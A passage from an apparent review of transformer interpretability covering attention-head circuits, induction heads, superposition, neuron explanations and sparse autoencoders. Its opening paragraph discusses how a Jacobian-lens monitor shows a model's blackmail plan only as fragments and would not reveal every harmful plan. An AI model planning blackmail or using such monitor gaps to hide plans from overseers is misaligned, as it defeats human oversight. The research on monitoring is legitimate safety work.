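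The Jacobian lens has other limits that matter for safety monitoring. It produces single tokens, so a plan to blackmail someone appeared only as fragments such as "black". A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers also make no sense. The few Jacobian-lens directions that are strongly active at any point account for at most 10% of the variation in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts that deserve a closer look, but they do not claim that every harmful plan would show up in it.

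## How can attention heads be read as circuits?

Virtual weights describe how one layer affects another at the same token. Only attention heads move information between tokens. Which tokens a head attends to depends on the text, so a fixed grid of weights like those in InceptionV1 can't describe these connections. Elhage and colleagues made heads readable by separately analyzing which tokens a head copies from and what it copies.

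### Splitting a head in two

In the usual description, a head multiplies each token's stream vector x by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query and an earlier token's key is an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the values. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the result into a vector that the head adds to the stream.

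W_Q and W_K only ever act as a pair, and so do W_O and W_V. Multiplying each pair together leaves two matrices:

- W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which sets the attention weights: Aᵢⱼ = softmax(xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ), taken over the tokens j up to token i
- W_OV = W_O W_V, which sets what the head adds at token i: Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. The softmax gives them attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If W_OV turns their vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head adds (0.88, 0.12) to the residual stream. Changing W_QK would alter the attention weights, and changing W_OV would alter the two vectors.

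Elhage and colleagues justified studying the two parts separately by imagining a model without MLP layers that is run twice, first to record every attention pattern and then with those patterns held fixed. Apart from normalisation, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so all the non-linear behaviour comes from computing the attention patterns.

### One term for each path

In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, the final stream vector is the token's embedding plus the output of each head. Multiplying this sum by the unembedding W_U gives the scores for the next token:

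scores at token i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ

Here tᵢ identifies the token at position i, W_E is the embedding matrix and h runs over the heads. Elhage and colleagues called this step path expansion because it turns a product of layers into a sum with one term for each route through the model. The first term is the same as a model with no layers, so it can capture only bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens), while each of the other terms belongs to one head.

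In a one-layer, attention-only transformer, two tables describe a head completely. Each has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, lists the attention score for every pair of tokens. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, lists how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of every next token. Together they encode three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams. For example, if "Israel" occurs earlier and the current token is "K", a head raises the score of "nes", as in "Knesset".

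Many of the largest entries describe copying, in which a token raises its own score. By one summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues said they understood the model as one understands a giant linear regression, with no mystery left in the algorithm but far too much detail for a person to keep in mind.

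The split also predicts a specific kind of mistake. A head might learn the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending to "keep" from both "in" and "at". Its OV circuit receives only "keep", so it can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose that full attention to "keep" would add 3 to the score of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay":

| Present token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
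|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| at | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The head makes the two correct phrases more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". One head can't avoid this error, whatever its weights, although other terms in the sum can partly cancel it. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their models. They did not measure how much the errors harmed predictions, but this was an early case of explaining a model's mistakes from its weights.

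### Attention as a flexible convolution

The expanded formula resembles a convolution. Write x for the input to some part of the network and y for what it computes:

- convolution: yᵢ = Σᵥ Wᵥ xᵢ₊ᵥ
- attention: yᵢ = W₀ xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Wₕ xⱼ

A convolution has one set of weights for each relative position v, and attention has one for each head. If a head always attends to the token v places away, its contribution to the output at position i is Wₕ xᵢ₊ᵥ, which has the same form as one term of a convolution. So 25 heads, each with a different fixed offset, could reproduce a five-by-five convolution. Elhage and colleagues concluded that attention generalises convolution. They cited Cordonnier and colleagues, who found that image models with attention often learn heads with fixed offsets.

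Many attention heads in language models don't attend at a fixed offset. A head that attends to the previous verb might copy from two tokens back in one sentence and nine in another. Elhage and colleagues suggested treating "previous verb" as a kind of position anyway. A researcher could then study an MLP neuron much as the Distill team studied curve detectors, by asking how the neuron responds to each input feature at each position. Each head would define a position, as a grid cell does in a vision network.

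Under this analogy, researchers can still read organised weights, but less easily. A list of heads has no natural layout like a convolution's grid, and researchers must also work out what each head attends to before they can interpret its weights.

### Tracing an induction head through a repeated name

In a model with two attention layers, the second layer reads a stream that already contains the output of the first. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one in three ways:

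- **Q-composition** changes the later head's queries.
- **K-composition** changes its keys.
- **V-composition** changes its values.

Q-composition and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it copies. V-composition makes two heads act like a single extra head. For instance, if both attend to the previous token, together they copy from two tokens back. When Elhage and colleagues removed all the V-composition terms from a two-layer model, its predictions got only slightly worse. K-composition mattered much more, because it produced what they called induction heads.

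An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name is now starting again:

1. At the first "urs", a head in layer 1 attends to the previous token and copies "D" into the stream. The vector at "urs" now also records that "D" came before it.
2. At the second "D", the induction head in layer 2 computes a query from "D".
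3. Its keys come from the copied information, so they describe the token before each position. The key at the first "urs" matches the query, and the head attends there.
4. Its OV circuit copies "urs" and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.
5. After the second "urs", the same steps lead to "ley".

If the layer 1 head attends only to the previous token, the part of the attention score responsible for this match is

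tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV(previous-token head) W_E tⱼ₋₁

The matrices in the middle form another table of token pairs. When its entries are large for identical tokens, the attention score is high at any position j where the preceding token is the same as the current token. An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because each key depends only on the token at its own position.

The strictest test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so the induction heads could not rely on familiar phrases or grammar. They still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier repetition. The weights were also consistent with the explanation, since each induction head's key-matching table tended to match tokens with themselves and its OV circuit tended to copy.

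Elhage and colleagues later corrected the diagram that had first led them to induction heads. It was meant to show how strongly each pair of heads composed, and it suggested that K-composition with a single previous-token head was the only important kind. But a bug in their software had made it measure something narrower, which was especially large for induction heads. In the corrected diagram, the connection to the previous-token head was still just as important, so the basic mechanism held up, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

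Induction heads also show what each side of the earlier dispute over attention weights got right. The induction head's own attention pattern correctly explains many predictions, because the head predicts the token it attends to. But the previous-token head's pattern does not show why that head matters. Gradients may also miss its importance, because once the induction head attends almost entirely to one position, small changes to the key have little effect.

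### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

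Reading the weights was impractical in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and must raise the score of the token it attends to. A head can meet this definition without using the circuit traced above. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different mechanism, in which the first head copies the position of the earlier occurrence and the induction head attends to the next position.

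In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, and the 500th-token advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in the same period. An advantage of 0.4 means the probability given to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high, as a geometric average. As one would expect, in the opening of *Harry Potter* the models became better at finishing "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

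This timing could have had another cause, such as heads in general starting to work together. So Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each head mix a token's key with the key before it:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This allows a single layer to form induction heads. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. In small models the team also removed heads one at a time. Without MLP layers, almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no such removals for the large models, and graded their evidence accordingly:

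| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, they added examples of induction heads that did more than copy. One attended to the matching word in an earlier sentence in another language. Another, given lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

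In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached a different conclusion about few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few worked examples. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output from prompts with correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

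Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads were both induction heads and function vector heads, but function vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, so removing one group could partly remove the other. They therefore removed only heads that ranked highly on one measure but not the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function vector heads then reduced few-shot accuracy a lot, while removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads.

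The comparison slightly favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot tasks and chose induction heads only for their attention patterns. But they tested the heads on different tasks from those they used to choose them, and the gap between the two types of head widened with model size.

The two papers also used different measures. On the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads may therefore contribute much to reusing earlier text without accounting for most of a model's ability to infer a task. The two kinds of head may still be related, since many function vector heads in the Pythia models first behaved like induction heads. Induction heads appeared around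 training step 1,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop function vector heads, but they did not test whether preventing induction would stop those heads from forming.

### Is a head the right unit?

The complete accounts of 2021 covered models without MLP layers. In a standard transformer, these layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought attention-only methods could explain less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLP layers. They had made little progress on MLP neurons, most of which they found hard to interpret.

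A single head may not be the right unit either. As in the "keep" example, one head can't separate several phrases that share a source token, so a model might spread each phrase over several heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a toy model that Anthropic trained on such phrases to study this possibility. If a real model spread phrases this way, no single head's pattern would explain the behaviour.

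In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for computations spread across several heads in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could copy information through its own mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and its features were harder to interpret. This is only moderate evidence that the model spreads computations across heads, because a mixture has more freedom than a single head and would probably have fitted better anyway. They called their results preliminary.

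In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) wrote that they suspected some features were spread across attention heads. But as of May 2026, Anthropic had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but clear from several heads together.

They did find the opposite problem, a head with several unrelated jobs. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, links the parts of a split word, links each line break to the previous one, and links the two tokens of a year such as 1776. It attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed. A neuron with several meanings adds the same direction to the residual stream whichever meaning applies, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish the meanings. A head, by contrast,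 can write each kind of information in a different direction, so it can have several jobs without superposition.

### Explaining attention scores through features

The QK circuit of a one-layer model lists pairs of tokens. In deeper layers, the stream contains much more than the present token, so researchers now expand attention scores into pairs of features. They usually get the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If feature a is active at strength zₐ on the query token, and feature b at strength z_b on the key token, then

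score = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ z_b (fₐᵀ W_QK f_b) + remaining terms

where fₐ and f_b are the features' directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a version of this formula. If two features have strengths of 2 and 3, and their directions give 0.5 through W_QK, that pair adds 3 to the score. The remaining terms cover constants and whatever the features fail to capture.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Their earlier method had shown only that the answer came from the first "Sally", without explaining why the model attended there. The new one found two steps:

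1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because a first-name feature matches a feature for titles before names. They add the information that Sally is the name of an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is an aunt's or uncle's name.

Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name only where these later heads computed their keys. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads, partly because other heads compensated. The two steps are the same K-composition as in the two-layer model, but they match meanings as well as tokens.

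Luger and colleagues found a similar case in poetry. A head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound, and then copies the line break like any other induction head. The approximate matching happens entirely in the QK circuit.

Attention heads can also make comparisons without copying any token. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and others do so if they conflict. Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear sign that the model first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question.

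Others break up attention scores without a sparse autoencoder:

- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies small groups of directions in queries and keys that produce high scores when they align.
- Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token.
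- *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weight matrices themselves into simple parts, and W_QK into pairs of those parts.

These methods assume that a few matches explain most of a score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that this held in a toy model only when the relevant features were present. In Pythia models, scores generally became easier to split into a few parts as training went on. Another option is to change the model, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to far fewer tokens. Five heads could then account for a connection between features that involved more than forty heads in the ordinary model.

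A score still doesn't fully explain an attention pattern, because the softmax weighs it against the scores of all the other earlier tokens. A head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored even lower, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find such cases. Some heads are also hard to describe briefly. Luger and colleagues studied one that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions and found that it also attends to relevant content in dialogue and sentiment tasks, using different features each time. They thought it probably had a single general function, but couldn't describe it precisely enough to test on new text.

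## Why did single neurons stop working as the unit of analysis?

Path expansion let researchers read attention-only models without knowing what any intermediate activation meant. It doesn't work for MLP layers, because a non-linear function acts on each neuron's summed input. MLP layers have a privileged basis, so researchers tried to work out what each neuron detects, as Olah's team had done with InceptionV1. This went badly, partly because the tools for doing it transferred poorly, and partly because most neurons did not seem to detect any one thing.

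### Searching for text that excites a neuron

Feature visualisation changes pixels in small steps, which a program can't do with tokens. It can instead adjust the tokens' embeddings and then replace each one with the nearest real token. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) adapted feature visualisation to BERT in *What does BERT dream of?*, but the text that results from this replacement may barely activate the neuron.

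Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, had more success by searching among real tokens. Their program starts with eight random texts of 12 tokens each and repeats two steps 300 times:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible token swap would improve a text, and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for every position.
2. Make 32 variants of each text with one swap apiece, run the model on all of them, and keep the best.

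The model has to run on the variants because a token swap is too large a change for the gradient to predict reliably. A search for high activation alone produces gibberish, so the program scores each text as

activation − λ × (the model's average loss per token)

Loss is low for text to which the model assigns high probability. The eight texts use different values of λ, so a researcher can choose between readable texts and ones that activate the neuron more strongly.

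One neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found triggers that are rare in ordinary text, such as the misspelling "exmaple", and "i.e. for example", which activated the neuron more strongly than the usual phrases. But the method was erratic, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 searches for this neuron. The neuron also had a clear theme only at activations above about 5, and many unrelated texts produced weaker responses. Baeumel and colleagues (2023) adapted the technique in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* and concluded that single neurons in BERT do not stand for clear-cut units such as words.

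Better search methods have since appeared. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) first grows several groups of short texts token by token, then improves them by swapping tokens. It keeps the groups apart so that one mediocre text can't take over. This method beat three earlier ones on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. But the paper tests it on directions from sparse autoencoders rather than on neurons, and still describes feature visualisation as underexplored for language models.

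### One neuron, three meanings

Most researchers ran the model on a large collection of text and read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can mislead. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same unit seemed to detect historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

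Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit in BERT, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. This suggests they were mostly not imagining the patterns, but the patterns changed with the dataset the sentences came from. The researchers attributed this to BERT representing similar sentences close together. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near one another, so they are similar whether or not the direction is meaningful.

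They also looked for directions with a more stable meaning, by checking whether a given word became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30% of unit-word pairs within a single collection, far above the 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% across all four collections.

These units were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker token representing the whole sentence, not MLP neurons. The rotation argument gives little reason to expect such coordinates to have individual meanings, and random directions did just as well, with patterns in 82% of their sets. The study is therefore weak evidence against MLP neurons as the unit of analysis. Its warning about top examples from a single collection applies to any unit, including neurons in image models, which researchers had mostly studied with ImageNet photographs.

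### GPT-4 as the annotator

Reading examples by hand also takes too long for a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to OpenAI's GPT-4. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five passages of 64 tokens that strongly excite a neuron, with the activation at each token rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation.
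2. Given only the explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation at every token of other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The explanations scored only 0.15 on average, and scores fell in deeper layers, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher, but OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting" in its announcement. Human-written explanations scored better than GPT-4's but still poorly, which suggests that the neurons were at least part of the problem.

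Even the high scores overstated how well the explanations worked. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites a neuron that responds to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well, because the test seldom penalises an explanation for being too broad.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used an invented example in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* to show how a wrong explanation can score well. In the example, a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". The test uses five passages that excite the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

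They therefore wrote new test sentences for 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the phrases the neurons responded to. One neuron that was supposed to respond to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Among these 300, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did not do better on the new test.

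Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's activation from one prompt into another. If a neuron represents years, this should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles their explanations implied. Each neuron could still contribute a little, since the model may spread its representation of a year over many neurons.

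### When two features can share a dimension

Superposition, which Olah and colleagues had proposed to explain the mixed car and dog neurons of InceptionV1, was still a conjecture in early 2022. Nobody had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network simple enough to show when it occurs. The input x is a list of invented features. Each is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

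h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance, Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over many inputs.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, how many it stores depends on how often the features are active. If they are always active, the network stores only the two most important, at right angles. If each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

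A case with two equally important features and one dimension can be worked by hand. Suppose each feature is active with probability p. The network can give them the weights 1 and −1, with no bias, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is zero, then h is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is exactly right. If x₂ is 0.2 instead, h falls to 0.4 and the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.2. Whenever both features are active, each error equals the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected cost is

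2 × 1/6 × p² = p²/3

Alternatively, the network can store x₁ perfectly and always guess the mean of x₂, which is p/2. The cost is then the variance of x₂:

p/3 − p²/4

Sharing gives a lower loss than keeping one feature when p is below 4/7. The loss is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 with one feature at p = 0.1, but 0.213 and 0.107 at p = 0.8. The threshold also depends on importance. If errors in x₂ count only a tenth as much as errors in x₁, it falls to 0.16, so a minor feature has to be rarer before sharing gives the lower loss. When Elhage and colleagues varied rarity and importance in trained networks, they found similarly abrupt switches between ignoring a feature, sharing a dimension and giving the feature its own dimension.

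Sharing helps only because of the ReLU. Without it, an x₁ of 0.6 would produce an output of −0.6 for x₂. In the pentagon, a feature with a value of 1 adds 0.31 to the total for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to the total for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative amounts, and a small negative bias removes much of the rest.

Larger networks with equally important features formed other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

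Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. Each member of an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Features in a tetrahedron get 3/4, those in a triangle 2/3 and those in a pentagon 2/5. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this neat geometry was peculiar to the toy model. A less exotic result may matter more for real networks: features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, while features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles. That fits the case of cars and dogs, which seldom share a picture.

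The hidden list h has no privileged basis, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. Another version applied a ReLU to h, which turned its entries into neurons. With ten features of varying importance and five neurons, the best networks did the following:

| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons store |
|---|---|
| At least 50% of the time | Five features, with one neuron each |
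| 20 to 50% | Three features with a neuron each, and three more shared between two neurons |
| 5 to 8% | Eight features, with every neuron mixed |
| At most 4% | Each feature as a pair of neurons |

Clean and mixed neurons can thus exist in the same network, as they do in InceptionV1. Based on the table, language models may have fewer clean neurons because text involves a huge number of rare features, such as references to one particular person. This is only a guess, because image features are rare too. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head. The toy model shows that superposition can be the best solution when features are rare, but it can't show that language models use it.

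### Designing neurons to be readable

A few months earlier, some of the same researchers had tried to build a language model with less superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual non-linear function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The activation function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax across the layer. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) stay roughly the same, whereas (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This shrinks features spread over many neurons but largely preserves those with their own neuron. Used alone, the function made models perform as if they were 30 to 50% smaller, but adding layer normalisation after it removed this penalty.

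To measure the benefit, the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model they came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated it and spent a minute or two deciding whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. The share of neurons that passed this test rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers and 50 billion parameters.

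The new models contained neurons that the team had been unable to find before. In the early layers, separate neurons responded to the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. Neurons in the late layers helped to spell out words, for example by predicting "rag" after "st" in "stragglers".

But the layer normalisation probably allowed superposition to return. It rescales the whole layer, so it can enlarge the small activations that SoLU has shrunk. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to detect "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of the weak responses had nothing to do with those words. He did not sort the passages blind, so the result is only suggestive. If it is typical, the model represents some features with small activations, which researchers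 miss when they look only at the strongest responses.

Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure for a related reason. A neuron's top examples show only whether it has one meaning when it responds strongly, so a design that rewards strong, clean responses can improve the score without making weak responses any cleaner. In Pythia-12B, the "example" neuron's strongest responses share one meaning, but its weaker responses are mixed.

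### Rival explanations for mixed neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, a neuron responds to several features because the model has more features to represent than neurons. Features might also share neurons by chance. If 100 features each land on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs will share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons remain free. In 2023, Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed that training can strengthen these chance overlaps instead of removing them, and called the result incidental polysemanticity.

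If neurons mix features by accident, separating the features should barely harm the model's performance, whereas undoing superposition should make the model worse. SoLU did make models worse until layer normalisation let them store overlapping features again, which Elhage and colleagues counted as circumstantial evidence for superposition. This evidence is not decisive, because normalisation also helps training in other ways, which was their original reason for adding it. Accidental mixing and superposition could also both occur in the same network.

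Elhage and colleagues also mention that some neurons may only look mixed because people lack the right concept. This had happened with the InceptionV1 neurons that help detect blurred backgrounds. A missing concept is unlikely to explain the cat and car neuron, but it could explain some of the many neurons that nobody can describe.

Other researchers doubt that features are single directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested that BERT represents some concepts only as clusters, with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A circle suits questions such as which day comes four days after Friday, because it puts Sunday next to Monday. Circles are compatible with superposition because they can overlap as directions can, but a method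 that looks for one direction at a time may break a circle into pieces.

In 2022, Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed analyzing networks in terms of polytopes, which are flat-sided regions of activation space. Each region corresponds to a pattern of ReLUs being on or off, and the network is linear within it. In the case with one dimension and two features, the boundary at zero separates a region that means x₁ from one that means x₂. Black and colleagues argued that regions can have a single meaning where directions don't. But even 20 neurons allow up to about a million patterns, so any practical description has to group the regions.

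### Small circuits made of neurons

Evidence from full-sized language models suggests that single neurons are more interpretable than early attempts to read them indicated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested over 100 features with linear probes restricted to a limited number of neurons. In early layers, the probes needed combinations of neurons, as one would expect from superposition. In middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to higher-level properties of the context.

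In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of its 458,752 MLP neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the neurons by their influence on the choice, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and a circuit of sparse autoencoder features was no smaller.

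Arora and colleagues found two reasons why neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons. Researchers had often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output to the residual stream instead of the activations of its neurons. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger, probably because the residual stream has no privileged basis. The rest of the gap came from using integrated gradients, which ranked neurons less accurately than a newer method related to layer-wise relevance propagation.

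The neurons in these circuits can still have several meanings. The test sentences follow a few templates, so they leave out most of the other things that might activate a neuron, and one that helps choose a verb here may do something unrelated in computer code. Olah's team had hoped to label each neuron of InceptionV1 once and use the label in every circuit, and finding a small circuit for one task doesn't make that possible again. It does show that neurons can be good enough for tracing a particular behaviour. Neurons are also part of the model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder is an additional network that only approximates the model's activations.

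## Did sparse autoencoders supply a better unit?

A sparse autoencoder is an additional network meant to undo superposition. If only a few features are active at a time, a program should be able to recover their overlapping directions from a large enough sample of activations. The autoencoder tries to do this without labels, so nobody has to decide beforehand what the features are.

### A method from neuroscience

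In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of small image patterns that could rebuild any patch of a natural photograph when just a few of them were added together. They got mostly short edges at various positions and angles, much like those that excite cells in the primary visual cortex. Barez and colleagues trace today's sparse autoencoders to this work and to similar mathematics in signal processing. In the 2010s, language researchers applied the idea to word vectors, which give each word one list of numbers whatever the context. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, for example, used it to separate the senses of ambiguous words such as "tie". In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of a transformer.

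Researchers therefore applied the method to language models without first applying it to InceptionV1. But it suited a hope Olah and colleagues had expressed in 2020 of unfolding a network into one with purer neurons.

Anthropic's researchers adopted sparse autoencoders after failing to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but single neurons still had several meanings. To see why, suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron detects only A, the model can assign the right token a probability of 1 in that context, but must divide the probability equally among three tokens in the others. Its average loss is ¾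 × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always divides the probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both. Bricken and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to separate the features after training.

### One activation and three features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from them:

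zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for that feature, b is a shared bias, and cᵢ works as a threshold. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

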